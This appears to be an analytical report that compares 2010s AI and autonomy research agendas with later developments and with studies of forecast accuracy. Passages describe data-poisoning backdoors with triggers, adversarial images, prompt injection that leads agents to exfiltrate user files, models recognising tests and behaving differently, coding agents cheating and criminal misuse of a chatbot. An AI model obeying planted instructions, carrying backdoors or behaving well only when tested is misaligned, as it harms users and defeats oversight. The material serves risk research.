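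For the largest model, those 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text. A 0.1% share would have required about 155,000 such documents, which would be far harder to slip onto the public web. However, gibberish is a mild form of sabotage, and the leading commercial models are much larger than those tested. Souly and colleagues also found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a similar backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off).

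Adding clean data can also make data poisoning more effective. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a language model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, trained on these lists alone, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users to the training data, the copy responded in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

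Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation based on a simple regression. Let a be how strongly training links German to the task of writing number lists, and b how strongly it links German to the name:

tendency to use German = a × task + b × name

Every poisoned example contains both the task and the name, so the data establish only that a + b = 1, and training tends to put most of the weight on the task (a) rather than the name (b). The clean examples contain the task without the name and have no tendency towards German. They push a down to 0 and b up to 1, so the name becomes a trigger even in conversations unrelated to numbers.

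The effect also appeared in a small image classifier, and in a model that learned from examples of cheating on tests. In that model, clean data raised the rate of misaligned answers from about 7% to 16% when the instructions resembled those in the cheating examples. These are small models in artificial settings, but the results show a weakness in the 2018 remedy. An inspector could find nothing wrong with any of the 5,000 lists, and could even train a test model on them without seeing the harm. The checking of training data counts as "partly adopted" for language models, because developers filter their data but can't yet predict what a model will learn from a mixture.

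### From altered pictures to hidden instructions

An attacker can also leave the training alone and choose an input that makes the finished network fail. To make an adversarial image, the attacker keeps the network's weights fixed and changes each colour value in the picture x by a small amount ε in the direction that increases the loss L, which training had reduced:

x′ = x + ε × sign(∂L/∂x)

An attacker's changes to a picture can be too small to notice, but they all push the network's score the same way. Suppose the picture has 150,000 colour values between 0 and 1, and raising any one by 1 would move the score by 0.01. If the attacker changes each value by 0.01 in the harmful direction, the score moves by 150,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 15. Random noise of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.04.

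In 2014 Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy used this method on a picture of a panda, and a good network classified it as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. Kevin Eykholt and colleagues later put stickers on a real stop sign. The network they tested classified it as a speed-limit sign in about 85% of video frames from a moving car.

The roadmaps covered such attacks in general terms. The Defense Science Board (2016), whose evidence ended in August 2015, warned that adversaries might stage misleading situations to "mis-train" a machine that learns in use. Haugh and colleagues wrote that machine learning had weaknesses "both during training of the AI and in operation", and imagined an attacker repeatedly triggering a drone's collision avoidance with illusions of nearby objects. The clearest early account was *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, February 2018),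 which described an altered stop sign that might crash a self-driving car.

The attacks seen on public streets were cruder than altered road signs. In July 2023 protesters in San Francisco stopped driverless taxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets, which a human driver would have got out and removed. There is no good public evidence that an altered sign has caused a crash in ordinary traffic, so the verdict for machines that act physically is "arose in another form".

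Language models made a much easier attack possible. If a user asks an AI agent to summarise a web page, and the page contains a sentence telling the agent to send the user's files to a stranger, the agent may obey. The model receives the user's request and the page as one sequence of tokens, and although developers train it to follow only the user, nothing in its design guarantees that it will. Unlike a network that misreads an adversarial image, the agent reads the hidden instruction correctly but wrongly treats it as one it should follow.

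Engineers largely solved a similar problem in databases by sending commands separately from data. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that developers may never be able to stop hidden instructions as completely.

In a public competition in spring 2025, people tried 1.8 million times to make 22 AI agents break their rules, using hidden instructions or direct requests. More than 60,000 attempts succeeded, and nearly all the agents broke most of the rules within 100 attempts. Defences then improved quickly. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that hidden instructions succeeded against its browser agent in 23.6% of tests without new safeguards and 11.2% with them. By November the rate for a newer model was about 1%. Even that is high for an agent that reads many pages. If each hostile page independently had a 1% chance of success, an agent that read 200 of them would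 have an 87% chance of obeying at least one.

Because of this danger, Anthropic at first offered the browser agent to only 1,000 users and blocked it from financial websites. The verdict for language-model systems is therefore "held back use", though the limits applied to agents and did little to slow the use of chatbots.

### One model for every purpose

The Defense Science Board defined an intelligent system as one "programmed or trained to operate within the bounds of a defined knowledge base". It also wrote that there was "no need to solve the long-term AI problem of general intelligence" to build valuable applications. That was true of the applications it discussed, such as planning repairs and clearing mines. But its definition did not cover a general chatbot, whose users decide what to use it for.

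The AI safety agendas covered machines with general ability, but their examples were mostly agents that learned by acting in the world, such as the cleaning robot in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016). Few people expected general ability to come from predicting text.

Defence writers treated language mainly as a way to give orders. The Defense Science Board recommended natural-language processing to fix "ineffective interfaces", because pointing and clicking is too slow in an emergency. *AI, Robots, and Swarms* (Ilachinski, 2017), a study from the defence research centre CNA, similarly listed language among the difficulties of "translating human goals into computer instructions". But Ilachinski also reported a clue that language could do more. A translation network had developed its own internal language, which helped it translate between different pairs of languages. Ilachinski counted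 this among the recent results showing that AI could surprise even its developers.

Tomas Mikolov, Armand Joulin and Marco Baroni came closer in *A Roadmap towards Machine Intelligence* (November 2015). They proposed teaching a machine general skills by communicating with it in language. But their machine would learn from a teacher in a small simulated world, whereas large language models learned from enormous amounts of existing text.

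### Misuse by the people who use the system

The Defense Science Board devoted a section to enemies with autonomous machines. It pointed out that anyone could buy a capable small drone online for $400, and it imagined software that found and exploited unknown security holes in real time. It was describing a foreign force with its own machines, whereas developers of language models have to worry about their own customers misusing the models. Amodei and colleagues came closer to this concern in 2016, when they named the use of machine learning to harm people as a related research problem, but they gave it only a line.

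Brundage and colleagues wrote entirely about misuse. Their report grew out of a workshop in Oxford in February 2017 and considered technology that already existed or was plausible within five years. They argued that attackers had always had to choose between many crude attacks and a few carefully tailored ones. For example, a criminal could send the same false email to a million people or spend days studying one rich victim. With AI, tailored attacks would take little effort, even for criminals who did not speak the victim's language.

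At the time they knew of no publicly documented attack that used AI, but some of their forecasts now look precise. They expected criminals who held data to ransom to use AI to estimate how much a victim could pay and to communicate with victims. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations, work out how much to demand from each, and write the ransom notes. The forecast was somewhat early, since the five-year period it covered had ended more than two years before.

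The verdict on misuse of language models is "held back use", because fear of misuse led OpenAI to release GPT-2 in stages. The forecast and that decision were not independent, since Brundage and two co-authors, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, worked at OpenAI by then. The report had also suggested that developers consider giving controlled access to a central system instead of publishing everything. OpenAI did this with GPT-3 in 2020, and most leading companies now do the same with their strongest models, so the verdict on that remedy is "adopted" for those models. Companies that publish their models' weights give up this control.

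Misuse of machines that act physically has caused harm but has not held back their use. Armies and armed groups have turned large numbers of cheap commercial drones into bombs, though people still steer most of them. This use of drones was fairly safe to predict, since the Islamic State had already done it.

### Influence on feelings and votes

Brundage and colleagues also warned that "convincing chatbots may elicit human trust" over long conversations, but they had deception by criminals in mind. Many people have since become attached to chatbots that nobody designed to deceive them. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional reliance on it. That is about 1.2 million people. The figure doesn't measure how many of them came to harm, and some may have had nobody else to talk to.

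Brundage and colleagues expected propagandists to tailor messages to each voter's weaknesses. Conversations with AI can change political opinions, but tailoring seems to matter less than they expected. In a 2025 study of nearly 77,000 people in Britain, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues found that personalising a model's arguments made them only slightly more persuasive. Models persuaded people mainly by giving them many factual claims, and the most persuasive versions made more false claims. The verdict on both kinds of influence is "arose in another form".

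The Defense Science Board had instead considered how software could analyze political opinion. It proposed a four-year, $75 million project to build software that would use social media and other sources to identify "the causal linkages behind emerging social movements." The aim was to help leaders see how a foreign crisis might develop and what effect their own actions would have.

### Models that recognise a test

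Testers in the 2010s worried that their tests would cover too few situations. They seldom asked whether a machine might behave well because it was being tested. The Defense Science Board did ask how anyone could "verify that systems are learning the right things", but its answer relied heavily on thousands of simulated trials.

Suppose a model misbehaves in a share r of real tasks, but recognises a share q of tests and always behaves well in those. Testers will then see it misbehave at a rate of

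observed rate = r × (1 − q)

If r is 5% and q is 80%, they will observe only 1%. Running more tests of the same kind makes the estimate more precise but no more accurate, so this problem differs from the shortage of test miles for driverless cars.

Models can already recognise many tests. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues showed several models 1,000 records of conversations and tasks, some from tests and some from real use. Given one record of each kind, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test record as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. This makes good test results harder to interpret, though recognising a test doesn't prove that a model will behave differently in it.

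The board's security advice might even have made the problem worse. It wanted machines to check their sensor readings against reality so that enemies could not deceive them with false signals. A machine that does this well may also be good at detecting when its surroundings are simulated.

### Power in a few companies

The defence writers saw early that companies were overtaking the armed forces in AI. The Defense Science Board wrote that "commercial market forces are accelerating progress", and in 2017 Ilachinski made the same point about key innovations. The board also described a lively market of start-ups and expected the technology to be "readily available to allies and adversaries alike". But both treated the shift mainly as a problem of whether the armed forces could buy quickly enough.

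Anyone can download capable models today, but training the best ones became so expensive that only a few companies could do it. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave contracts worth up to $200 million each to four of them: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Only Google was among the ten companies that the board had named as leading investors. OpenAI was founded four months after the board stopped gathering evidence.

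Brundage and colleagues mentioned "corporate/state control of the technology" but put it outside the scope of their report. They did foresee one of its technical consequences, noting that if many robots depend on the same AI system, one attack could make them all fail together. The same is true of the many products that now depend on one company's language model.

### Could the writers have known?

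The table gives an early public clue to each problem and asks whether it was available to the 2016 board.

| Problem | Early clue | Public by August 2015? | Main reason for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One general model for many uses | OpenAI's first GPT model (June 2018) | No | Timing |
| Language as a route to general ability | A network that predicts text learns to judge the mood of reviews (April 2017) | No | Timing |
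| Misuse by customers | Criminals' long use of automated hacking tools | Yes | Remit |
| Influence on users | People's attachment to Microsoft's Xiaoice chatbot in China (2014–2015) | Yes | Remit |
| Recognising a test | Diesel engines programmed to pass emissions tests (1998) | Yes | Oversight |
| Power in a few companies | Google's purchase of DeepMind (January 2014) | Partly | Remit |

The first two gaps are easy to excuse in 2015 but a little harder to excuse in September 2018, because the first GPT model had set new records on nine of twelve language tasks three months earlier. But that model still needed separate training for each task, and predicting a general assistant from it would have taken unusual foresight.

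The sponsors' instructions explain most of the other gaps. The Pentagon asked the board what stood in the way of wider military use of autonomy, so the board had no reason to consider lonely chatbot users. Haugh and colleagues had an even narrower assignment, to summarise academic work on testing. Other researchers set their own limits. Brundage and colleagues excluded accidents and the effects of competition between companies, while Amodei and colleagues chose to write about accidents and so had little to say about misuse. Someone who read both reports in 2018 would have had a much better list of risks than either group produced.

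Test recognition, in which a system detects a test and behaves differently during it, is the hardest gap to excuse because it bears directly on testing. In 1998 seven makers of diesel engines settled American claims that their engines met pollution limits in official tests and exceeded them on the road. Engineers had programmed those engines to cheat, but in March 2018 Joel Lehman and colleagues described a case that nobody had programmed. The biologist Charles Ofria had tried to remove fast-copying programs from a simulated population by measuring each one in a separate test environment. The programs evolved to recognise that environment and stop copying themselves while in it.

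Six months later, Haugh and colleagues listed ten challenges, none of which concerned a machine that behaves differently when it is being tested. They did recommend cognitive instrumentation, and Anthropic's auditors later used measurements of this kind to find that a model had recognised a test without writing that it had.

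## What does the record say about forecasting research agendas?

The groups of the 2010s were good at naming problems. All ten testing challenges from 2018 were still current in 2025, and all five accident problems from 2016 later appeared in language-model systems. The groups were much worse at predicting which safeguards would arrive soon, and they often misjudged which technology would cause a problem. Researchers have also checked older technology forecasts, and their results help show whether this record is unusual.

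### Earlier studies of technology forecasts

The most favourable result comes from the US Army's own laboratory. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, collected 81 forecasts from the 1990s about military technology in 2020. The forecasts came from five sources, including an adventure novel by an Army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists judged whether each technology existed anywhere in the world as a finished and tested system, a commercial product or a field experiment. The forecasts scored 76% on average, with partial credit for near misses. Those about sensors, computing and communications averaged 87%, while those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 65%.

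Several of Kott and Perconti's choices probably raised the score. They left out statements that were too vague to judge, and they changed "X may be possible if research goes well" to "X will be available". They also counted a robot scout as a success if it existed, even if no commander would rely on it, while the roadmaps of the 2010s were mostly about reliance. They didn't count important technologies that nobody had predicted, which they call a profound limitation.

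Kott and Perconti also report that 89% of the forecasts pointed in valid directions, meaning that research on the subject had advanced and was still active. This is a weak test because armed forces pay for much of that research, so officials who believe a forecast can keep its subject active.

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, found much lower success rates. They counted a forecast as successful if its predicted year for an event was off by no more than 30% of the time between the forecast and that year. About 38% to 39% of forecasts for the next ten years succeeded, but only 14% of those for 11 years or more. Of the nine features they examined, only the forecasting method and the length of the forecast had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative methods did better than qualitative ones,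 but forecasters tend to use them where they have a long series of data, and those questions may be easier to forecast by any method.

Much of the gap between 76% and 14% could come from the scoring rules. Suppose somebody predicted in 2000 that armed drone swarms would arrive in 2020. Fye and colleagues would count the prediction as correct if the swarms arrived any year from 2014 to 2026, while Kott and Perconti would accept any year up to 2020. If the swarms arrived in 2008, only Kott and Perconti would count the prediction as correct, and if they arrived in 2024, only Fye and colleagues would.

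This difference also explains why information technology did so well in the Army study, even though the Defense Science Board's 2016 forecasts were wrong mainly about language models. A forecast that a technology will exist by a certain date is still correct if the technology arrives much earlier. In the 2016 survey of AI researchers, the forecast for the Putnam mathematics contest was about 25 years too late, but "available by 2050" would have been correct.

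The work by Fye and colleagues grew out of a study for the Pentagon. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), the final version is dated August 2012 and warns against forecasts without dates, measures or testable events. That was a month after the Defense Science Board published its first autonomy report. Four years later, the board still sorted features into "near term" and "long term" without giving years.

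In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), Albright did another long-range check, using a 1967 list of a hundred innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener thought very likely by 2000. A panel of technologists and futurists judged fewer than half of the forecasts to be good and timely, but about 80% of those on computers and communications. Albright attributed the difference to the fact that computers were already becoming steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967, so forecasters had a trend to extend. Most safeguards for autonomous systems have no such trend. One of the few that researchers have measured in the same way for years is accuracy on CIFAR-10 images altered to fool a classifier.

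Delphi surveys ask experts the same questions in several rounds and show them a summary of the group's answers between rounds. In one such survey in 1981, experts predicted that nine developments in mental health care would happen and nine others would not. Thirty years later, Parente and Anderson-Parente judged 13 of the 18 predictions correct. Coin tosses would get at least 13 right about 5% of the time. The result is encouraging, but it rests on very few predictions.

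Japan has much more experience with the method. Its government has run large Delphi surveys on science and technology roughly every five years since 1971, asking experts when hundreds of possible advances will happen. Japanese evaluators later judged that about two-thirds of the advances in the earliest surveys had happened at least partly, but only a minority fully. "Partly" is a broad category, and some advances may have come many years after the date the experts gave.

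Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, reviewed this literature for a grantmaking foundation and concluded that it was hard to learn much from it. Forecasters seldom gave probabilities, had little reason to try hard, and often made predictions that nobody could check. A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is easy to score, but a 1964 forecast of "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000 is not, because it is unclear whether a chess computer qualifies.

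Muehlhauser also points out that most studies lack a baseline, the score a simple method would have achieved. Fye and colleagues did compare their long-term forecasts with random guesses and concluded that the guesses were better, but Muehlhauser finds that comparison unconvincing.

| Study | Sample | Test of success | Success rate | Main weakness | What it scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kott and Perconti | 81 military forecasts for 2020 | The technology exists by 2020 | 76% | Ignores technologies that nobody predicted | Solutions |
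| Fye and colleagues | Technology forecasts that gave a year | The event happens close to that year | 38–39% up to ten years, 14% beyond | Better methods may have had easier questions | Dates |
| Albright | 100 innovations listed in 1967 | A panel calls the forecast good and timely | Under 50% | One list and one panel | Solutions, and dates loosely |
| Parente and Anderson-Parente | 18 Delphi predictions from 1981 | The event had or had not happened by 2011 | 72% | Very few questions | Events |
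| Evaluations of Japan's early Delphi surveys | Hundreds of topics in each survey | Experts judge the topic realised | About two-thirds, at least in part | Partial success is easy to grant | Mainly solutions |
| Muehlhauser | Earlier studies and forecasts | None | None given | Finds no study good enough to settle the question | – |

None of these studies scored a list of problems, so nobody knows how often a typical expert panel names the right ones, and it would be a mistake to compare the roadmaps' precision with the Army's 76%. The closest comparison is the Defense Science Board's 2016 table of features, which forecast technologies and did poorly on the safeguards.

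### Why were the problems right and the timing wrong?

Problems may be easier to name than solutions. Most of the problems in the engineering roadmaps already existed when the panels met, and would remain until somebody solved them. Forecasting a solution means predicting what somebody will invent and when.

A forecast deserves little credit for naming an old problem. As a simple baseline, someone who copied out the 2018 list of testing challenges in 2025 would have been right about all ten, by the most generous count. A panel that lists its members' current problems will probably look just as accurate in seven years.

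This explanation would be weaker if panels did equally well with problems that nobody had yet met in practice. The AI safety agendas offer some evidence that they did. In 2016 few people had used a learning agent for ordinary work, yet coding agents later cheated much as Amodei and colleagues had feared. The groups were also fairly good at naming remedies. Of the remedies scored for the 2010s roadmaps, only penalties for side effects were not adopted at all, although many of the others were adopted only in part. The groups seem to have had more trouble judging when a remedy would work well enough and whether anyone would use it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) reports that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, which also suggests that adoption is the weak point.

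Panels may also forecast by extending the technology they know, as the Defense Science Board did when it expected transparent decision logic soon and treated language as a way to give robots orders. A panel that described a new technology's problems before its members had worked with it would count against this explanation, as would one that did no better after the technology had arrived. The 2015 roadmap by Mikolov, Joulin and Baroni is partly an example of the first kind, but its small simulated world was typical of learning agents at the time.

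Vagueness is a less flattering explanation. Let q be the share of items so broad that a scorer will accept them whatever happens, and s the success rate of the rest:

observed success rate = q + (1 − q) × s

If half the items are that broad and 40% of the others succeed, the list will appear to be 70% right. To test whether vagueness explains the record, one group of people could rate each item's precision and a separate group could rate its success. If the precise items did as well as the vague ones, vagueness would not be the explanation. The Army study is some evidence against the vagueness explanation, because its forecasts still scored 76% after the vaguest were removed. However, the assessors often had to guess what the remaining forecasts meant.

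Sponsors also influence what a panel lists, as the Pentagon did through its instructions to its advisers. Their influence explains what panels omit better than what they include. The Lloyd's Register Foundation was not buying aircraft, but its 2016 review listed assurance and certification, as the American lists did. A cleaner test would give two similar panels the same evidence but different sponsors. If both produced the same list with the same gaps, the sponsor would not be the cause.

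These explanations are compatible, and the evidence isn't enough to separate them completely. Probably, many of the hits came from persistence and broad wording, and many of the misses came from sponsors' questions and familiar technology. If so, a long record of correct headings is weak evidence that a panel can foresee anything.

### The agendas of 2023 to 2026

Five recent agendas show whether the people who write such lists have changed their methods. They are also a test of the claim about familiar technology, because anyone writing after November 2022 would have known about language models.

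NASA and Boeing began work on a "Vision 2045" for verifying autonomous aircraft before that year. Their *2022 Autonomy Verification & Validation Workshop*, which NASA published in 2023, sets out the plan. Its questions include whether current tests suit learned components, where certification standards fall short and how people's roles will change. The National Research Council committee had all three concerns in 2014. A newer question is how engineers will replace the undocumented ways pilots add safety, such as noticing an odd noise. The project was meant to inform NASA's funding requirements, and its team included three aerospace companies and three universities, so people who may later apply for the money were helping to say what it should fund. Their list may still be right, but they have little reason to write that a problem needs no more research.

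The summary of *Autonomy Verification & Validation Roadmap and Vision 2045*, from a university's Center for Autonomy, singles out algorithms that learn from data as a challenge. In 2014, the committee was more concerned about systems that would keep learning in flight.

Leahy, Asgari and colleagues wrote *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2024) for a working group of the engineering society IEEE. They begin with requirements, as Rozier had in 2016, and ask how to turn "reasonable" behaviour into something a verifier can check. They also want machines to detect when their internal model no longer matches the world, which resembles the 2018 challenge of comparing AI models to reality. Their most ambitious idea is a machine that updates its own verification, for instance by running new simulations after its surroundings change. They order their recommendations by when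 usable solutions are likely to appear, but add that "no specific timescale is implied". Someone scoring the paper later could check whether each pair of solutions appeared in the predicted order, but not whether any solution was late.

The National Academies, whose research council produced the 2014 aviation report, published *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* in 2025. It lists ten research gaps. At least six continue older concerns: data requirements, changing conditions, explanations, verification of larger networks, testing throughout a system's life, and "shortcut learning", in which a network relies on an accidental clue, such as the brightness of a picture.

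The clearest additions concern uncertainty. A survey drone that predicts a glider's path should also give a region where the glider is likely to be. If it claims 99% confidence in such regions, the glider should be inside them about 99% of the time. The National Academies found no general method for representing or checking uncertainty about predictions this complex. For every gap, the agenda lists something as "needed" but gives no way to tell whether researchers have supplied it.

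The Singapore Consensus covers general-purpose AI and leaves out narrow systems such as self-driving cars. More than a hundred people from 13 countries contributed. Its sections on specification, validation, verification and control use much the same divisions as the 2015 priorities of Russell, Dewey and Tegmark. Russell and Tegmark also sat on its steering committee. It adds many topics missing from the 2010s lists, including models that recognise when they are being tested, sexual images made without consent, the safety of downloadable models, and AI companies' use of AI to oversee their own AI. It also makes society's ability to absorb failures a separate research area, because prevention has not been enough.

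Some of its threats have only loose dates. It states that a major biological attack with AI's help "may be possible within months or years". This claim can't be proven false, because even if no attack happens by 2036, one may still have been possible.

Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, report on a June 2024 workshop in the Netherlands. They return to the gap between simulation and reality, run-time monitoring, and evidence that would convince a regulator. A newer aim is to combine two established designs for control software, one that keeps a system within safe limits and one that reasons openly about goals. Unlike the other groups, they assign their deliverables to periods of years.

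| Agenda | Mainly repeats | Clearest addition | Dates | Probabilities | Test of completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's Vision 2045 | Certification, testing, people's roles | Replacing pilots' unwritten contributions to safety | 2045 for the whole vision | Not requested in the plan | Not requested in the plan |
| Leahy and colleagues | Requirements, monitoring | Machines that renew their own verification | Order only | None | None |
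| National Academies | Data, explanations, verification | Uncertainty about complex predictions | None | None | None |
| Casper and Mindermann | Specification, verification, control | Society's resilience, models that recognise tests | Loose, for some threats | None | None |
| Farrell and colleagues | Simulation gap, monitoring, certification | Combining two designs for control software | Periods of 10 years or more | None | None |

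The repetition is weaker evidence than it would be from five separate groups, because the groups overlapped. Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and Brian Logan, for example, contributed to both the IEEE paper and the Dutch workshop.

The engineering agendas still contain little about language models. Leahy and colleagues treat the verification of AI as a separate subject that others have addressed. The roadmap by Farrell and colleagues mentions large language models only as heavy users of energy. The National Academies discuss them more, but mainly to say that they are not ready for safety-critical use and that current verification methods cannot scale to them. This fits the claim that panels extend the technology they know, although a sensible division of labour would look much the same. A drone that uses a language model to plan its flights might not be covered by either kind of agenda. The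 Singapore definition covers general-purpose models that produce robotic actions, but it was written mostly with chatbots and software agents in mind.

The periods in the Dutch report are an improvement, but its forecasts would still be hard to score. "Curated benchmark case studies" should arrive within ten years, but the report already describes 11 case studies and doesn't specify how many more would be enough. It places "reusable assurance case patterns" in years 10 to 20, but Hawkins and colleagues published a set for machine learning in 2021. It is also unclear whether the years are counted from the workshop in 2024 or the report in 2026.

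In 2016 the Defense Science Board expected provably correct emergent behaviour in the near term. Farrell and colleagues later made a more cautious forecast, which is encouraging. They put certified autonomy that combines learning with explicit reasoning more than 20 years away. They may now be too pessimistic about the part that depends on proofs, because AI made proofs much easier to produce after their workshop.

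### A current item as a scorable forecast

Farrell and colleagues also place the deliverable "broad regulatory acceptance" more than 20 years away. "Broad" could mean one approved product or a whole industry, so we first have to choose a meaning. Civil aviation is a good place to look because its authorities keep records and already grade failures by their consequences, with "hazardous" and "catastrophic" as the two worst grades.

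| Part of the forecast | Wording |
|---|---|
| Claim | The European and American aviation authorities will each have certified at least one system in which a trained neural network performs a function whose failure would be hazardous or catastrophic |
| Date | 31 December 2036 |
| Resolution rule | The authority or the manufacturer publicly confirms the approval and the grade. The approval must cover ordinary service, so test permits and exemptions do not count. Two people who had no part in the agenda decide, and a third settles any disagreement |
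| Technology assumed | Most machine-learning systems that the two authorities have approved by then use networks whose weights are fixed before installation. Otherwise the forecast is void |
| Chance that the assumption holds | 85% |
| Chance of the claim if it does | 35% |

The percentages are judgements, and a real panel should supply its own. Ten years is a long time, and manufacturers have already taken learned systems to the European authority. But the main technical standard has been delayed repeatedly, and developers are advised to start with less critical functions, so the chance is probably below one half.

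The resolution rule has to require public confirmation because manufacturers' safety assessments are usually private. Muehlhauser had the same problem with forecasts that were precise but could not be checked against any public record. If the manufacturers refuse to say, the judges will have to record the forecast as unresolved.

The assumption about technology addresses the most damaging failure of the 2010s lists. By 2036 engineers might use AI to write conventional flight software with machine-checked proofs, and then few aircraft would need a learned component. Calling the forecast wrong in that case would hide the fact that the technology had changed. But a forecaster could excuse any mistake by saying the technology had changed, so the assumption needs its own probability and score. The chance that both the assumption and the claim hold is 0.85 × 0.35, or about 30%.

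Under the Brier score, where lower is better, the forecaster would score 0.12 if the claim failed and 0.42 if it came true, while someone who answered 50% would score 0.25 either way. One result would be little evidence of the panel's judgement. Thirty such items would give much more, particularly if the panel's scores were compared with those from a simple rule, such as always predicting "no approval by the deadline", on the same questions.

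The agenda should also set aside money for checking its forecasts and name the person who will do it. Forecasters have little reason to be careful if they expect nobody to check their work. Muehlhauser found that the people who made or funded even the best-known long-range studies had apparently never checked them.

### Do agendas need to predict anything?

An agenda brings people together, gives them a shared vocabulary and helps a funder decide what to support. Many agenda writers would say that prediction was never the purpose. The National Academies' *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) states that accuracy is "not necessarily required" even for a successful forecast. Rowe and Wright, whom Kott and Perconti cite, suggest that a group's agreement may be more valuable than its accuracy.

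The recent agendas give this view some support. The Dutch workshop introduced specialists in mathematical proof to people who build robots, two groups that had mostly published separately. At the Singapore meeting, researchers from American and Chinese companies agreed on a list of safety problems. Broad wording probably helped, since a hundred people can agree on "better evaluations" more easily than on a percentage.

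Decisions about priorities contain predictions. A funder who pays for research on uncertainty instead of better test ranges is predicting that uncertainty will matter more, or that research will do more to solve it. If the agenda doesn't state that prediction, nobody can check later whether it was right. Coordination can also make a mistake more harmful, because everyone makes it together.

An agenda can state its bets as pairs of forecasts. Suppose a panel thinks the aviation approvals have a 40% chance if the delayed technical standard comes out by the end of 2027, and a 20% chance if it does not. With a 75% chance of publication, these figures combine to give the 35% in the table:

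0.75 × 0.40 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.35

The 20-point gap shows how strongly the panel connects the standard with later approvals. It overstates the standard's own value, because the same technical difficulties could delay both. Only one of the two forecasts can be checked, but a scorer could still judge over many items whether the panel's probabilities were reasonable.

A group also doesn't have to agree on the numbers. Members can agree on the problems and then give their probabilities privately, and the agenda can print the median and the range. A wide range would be useful to a funder because it shows that the experts disagree about a problem they all endorsed.

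Completion tests are even easier and need no probabilities. The National Academies want benchmark data sets for five kinds of machine-learning component. A reader in 2030 could count how many of the five had a public data set that at least three independent groups had used. That count would test whether the agenda had coordinated anything, which its defenders say is its purpose.

People who know they will be scored may choose safe items or problems that are easy to measure, and early research often has no measurable result for years. Agendas should therefore leave room for open questions and include forecasts only for the few items that will direct the most money or delay the most products.
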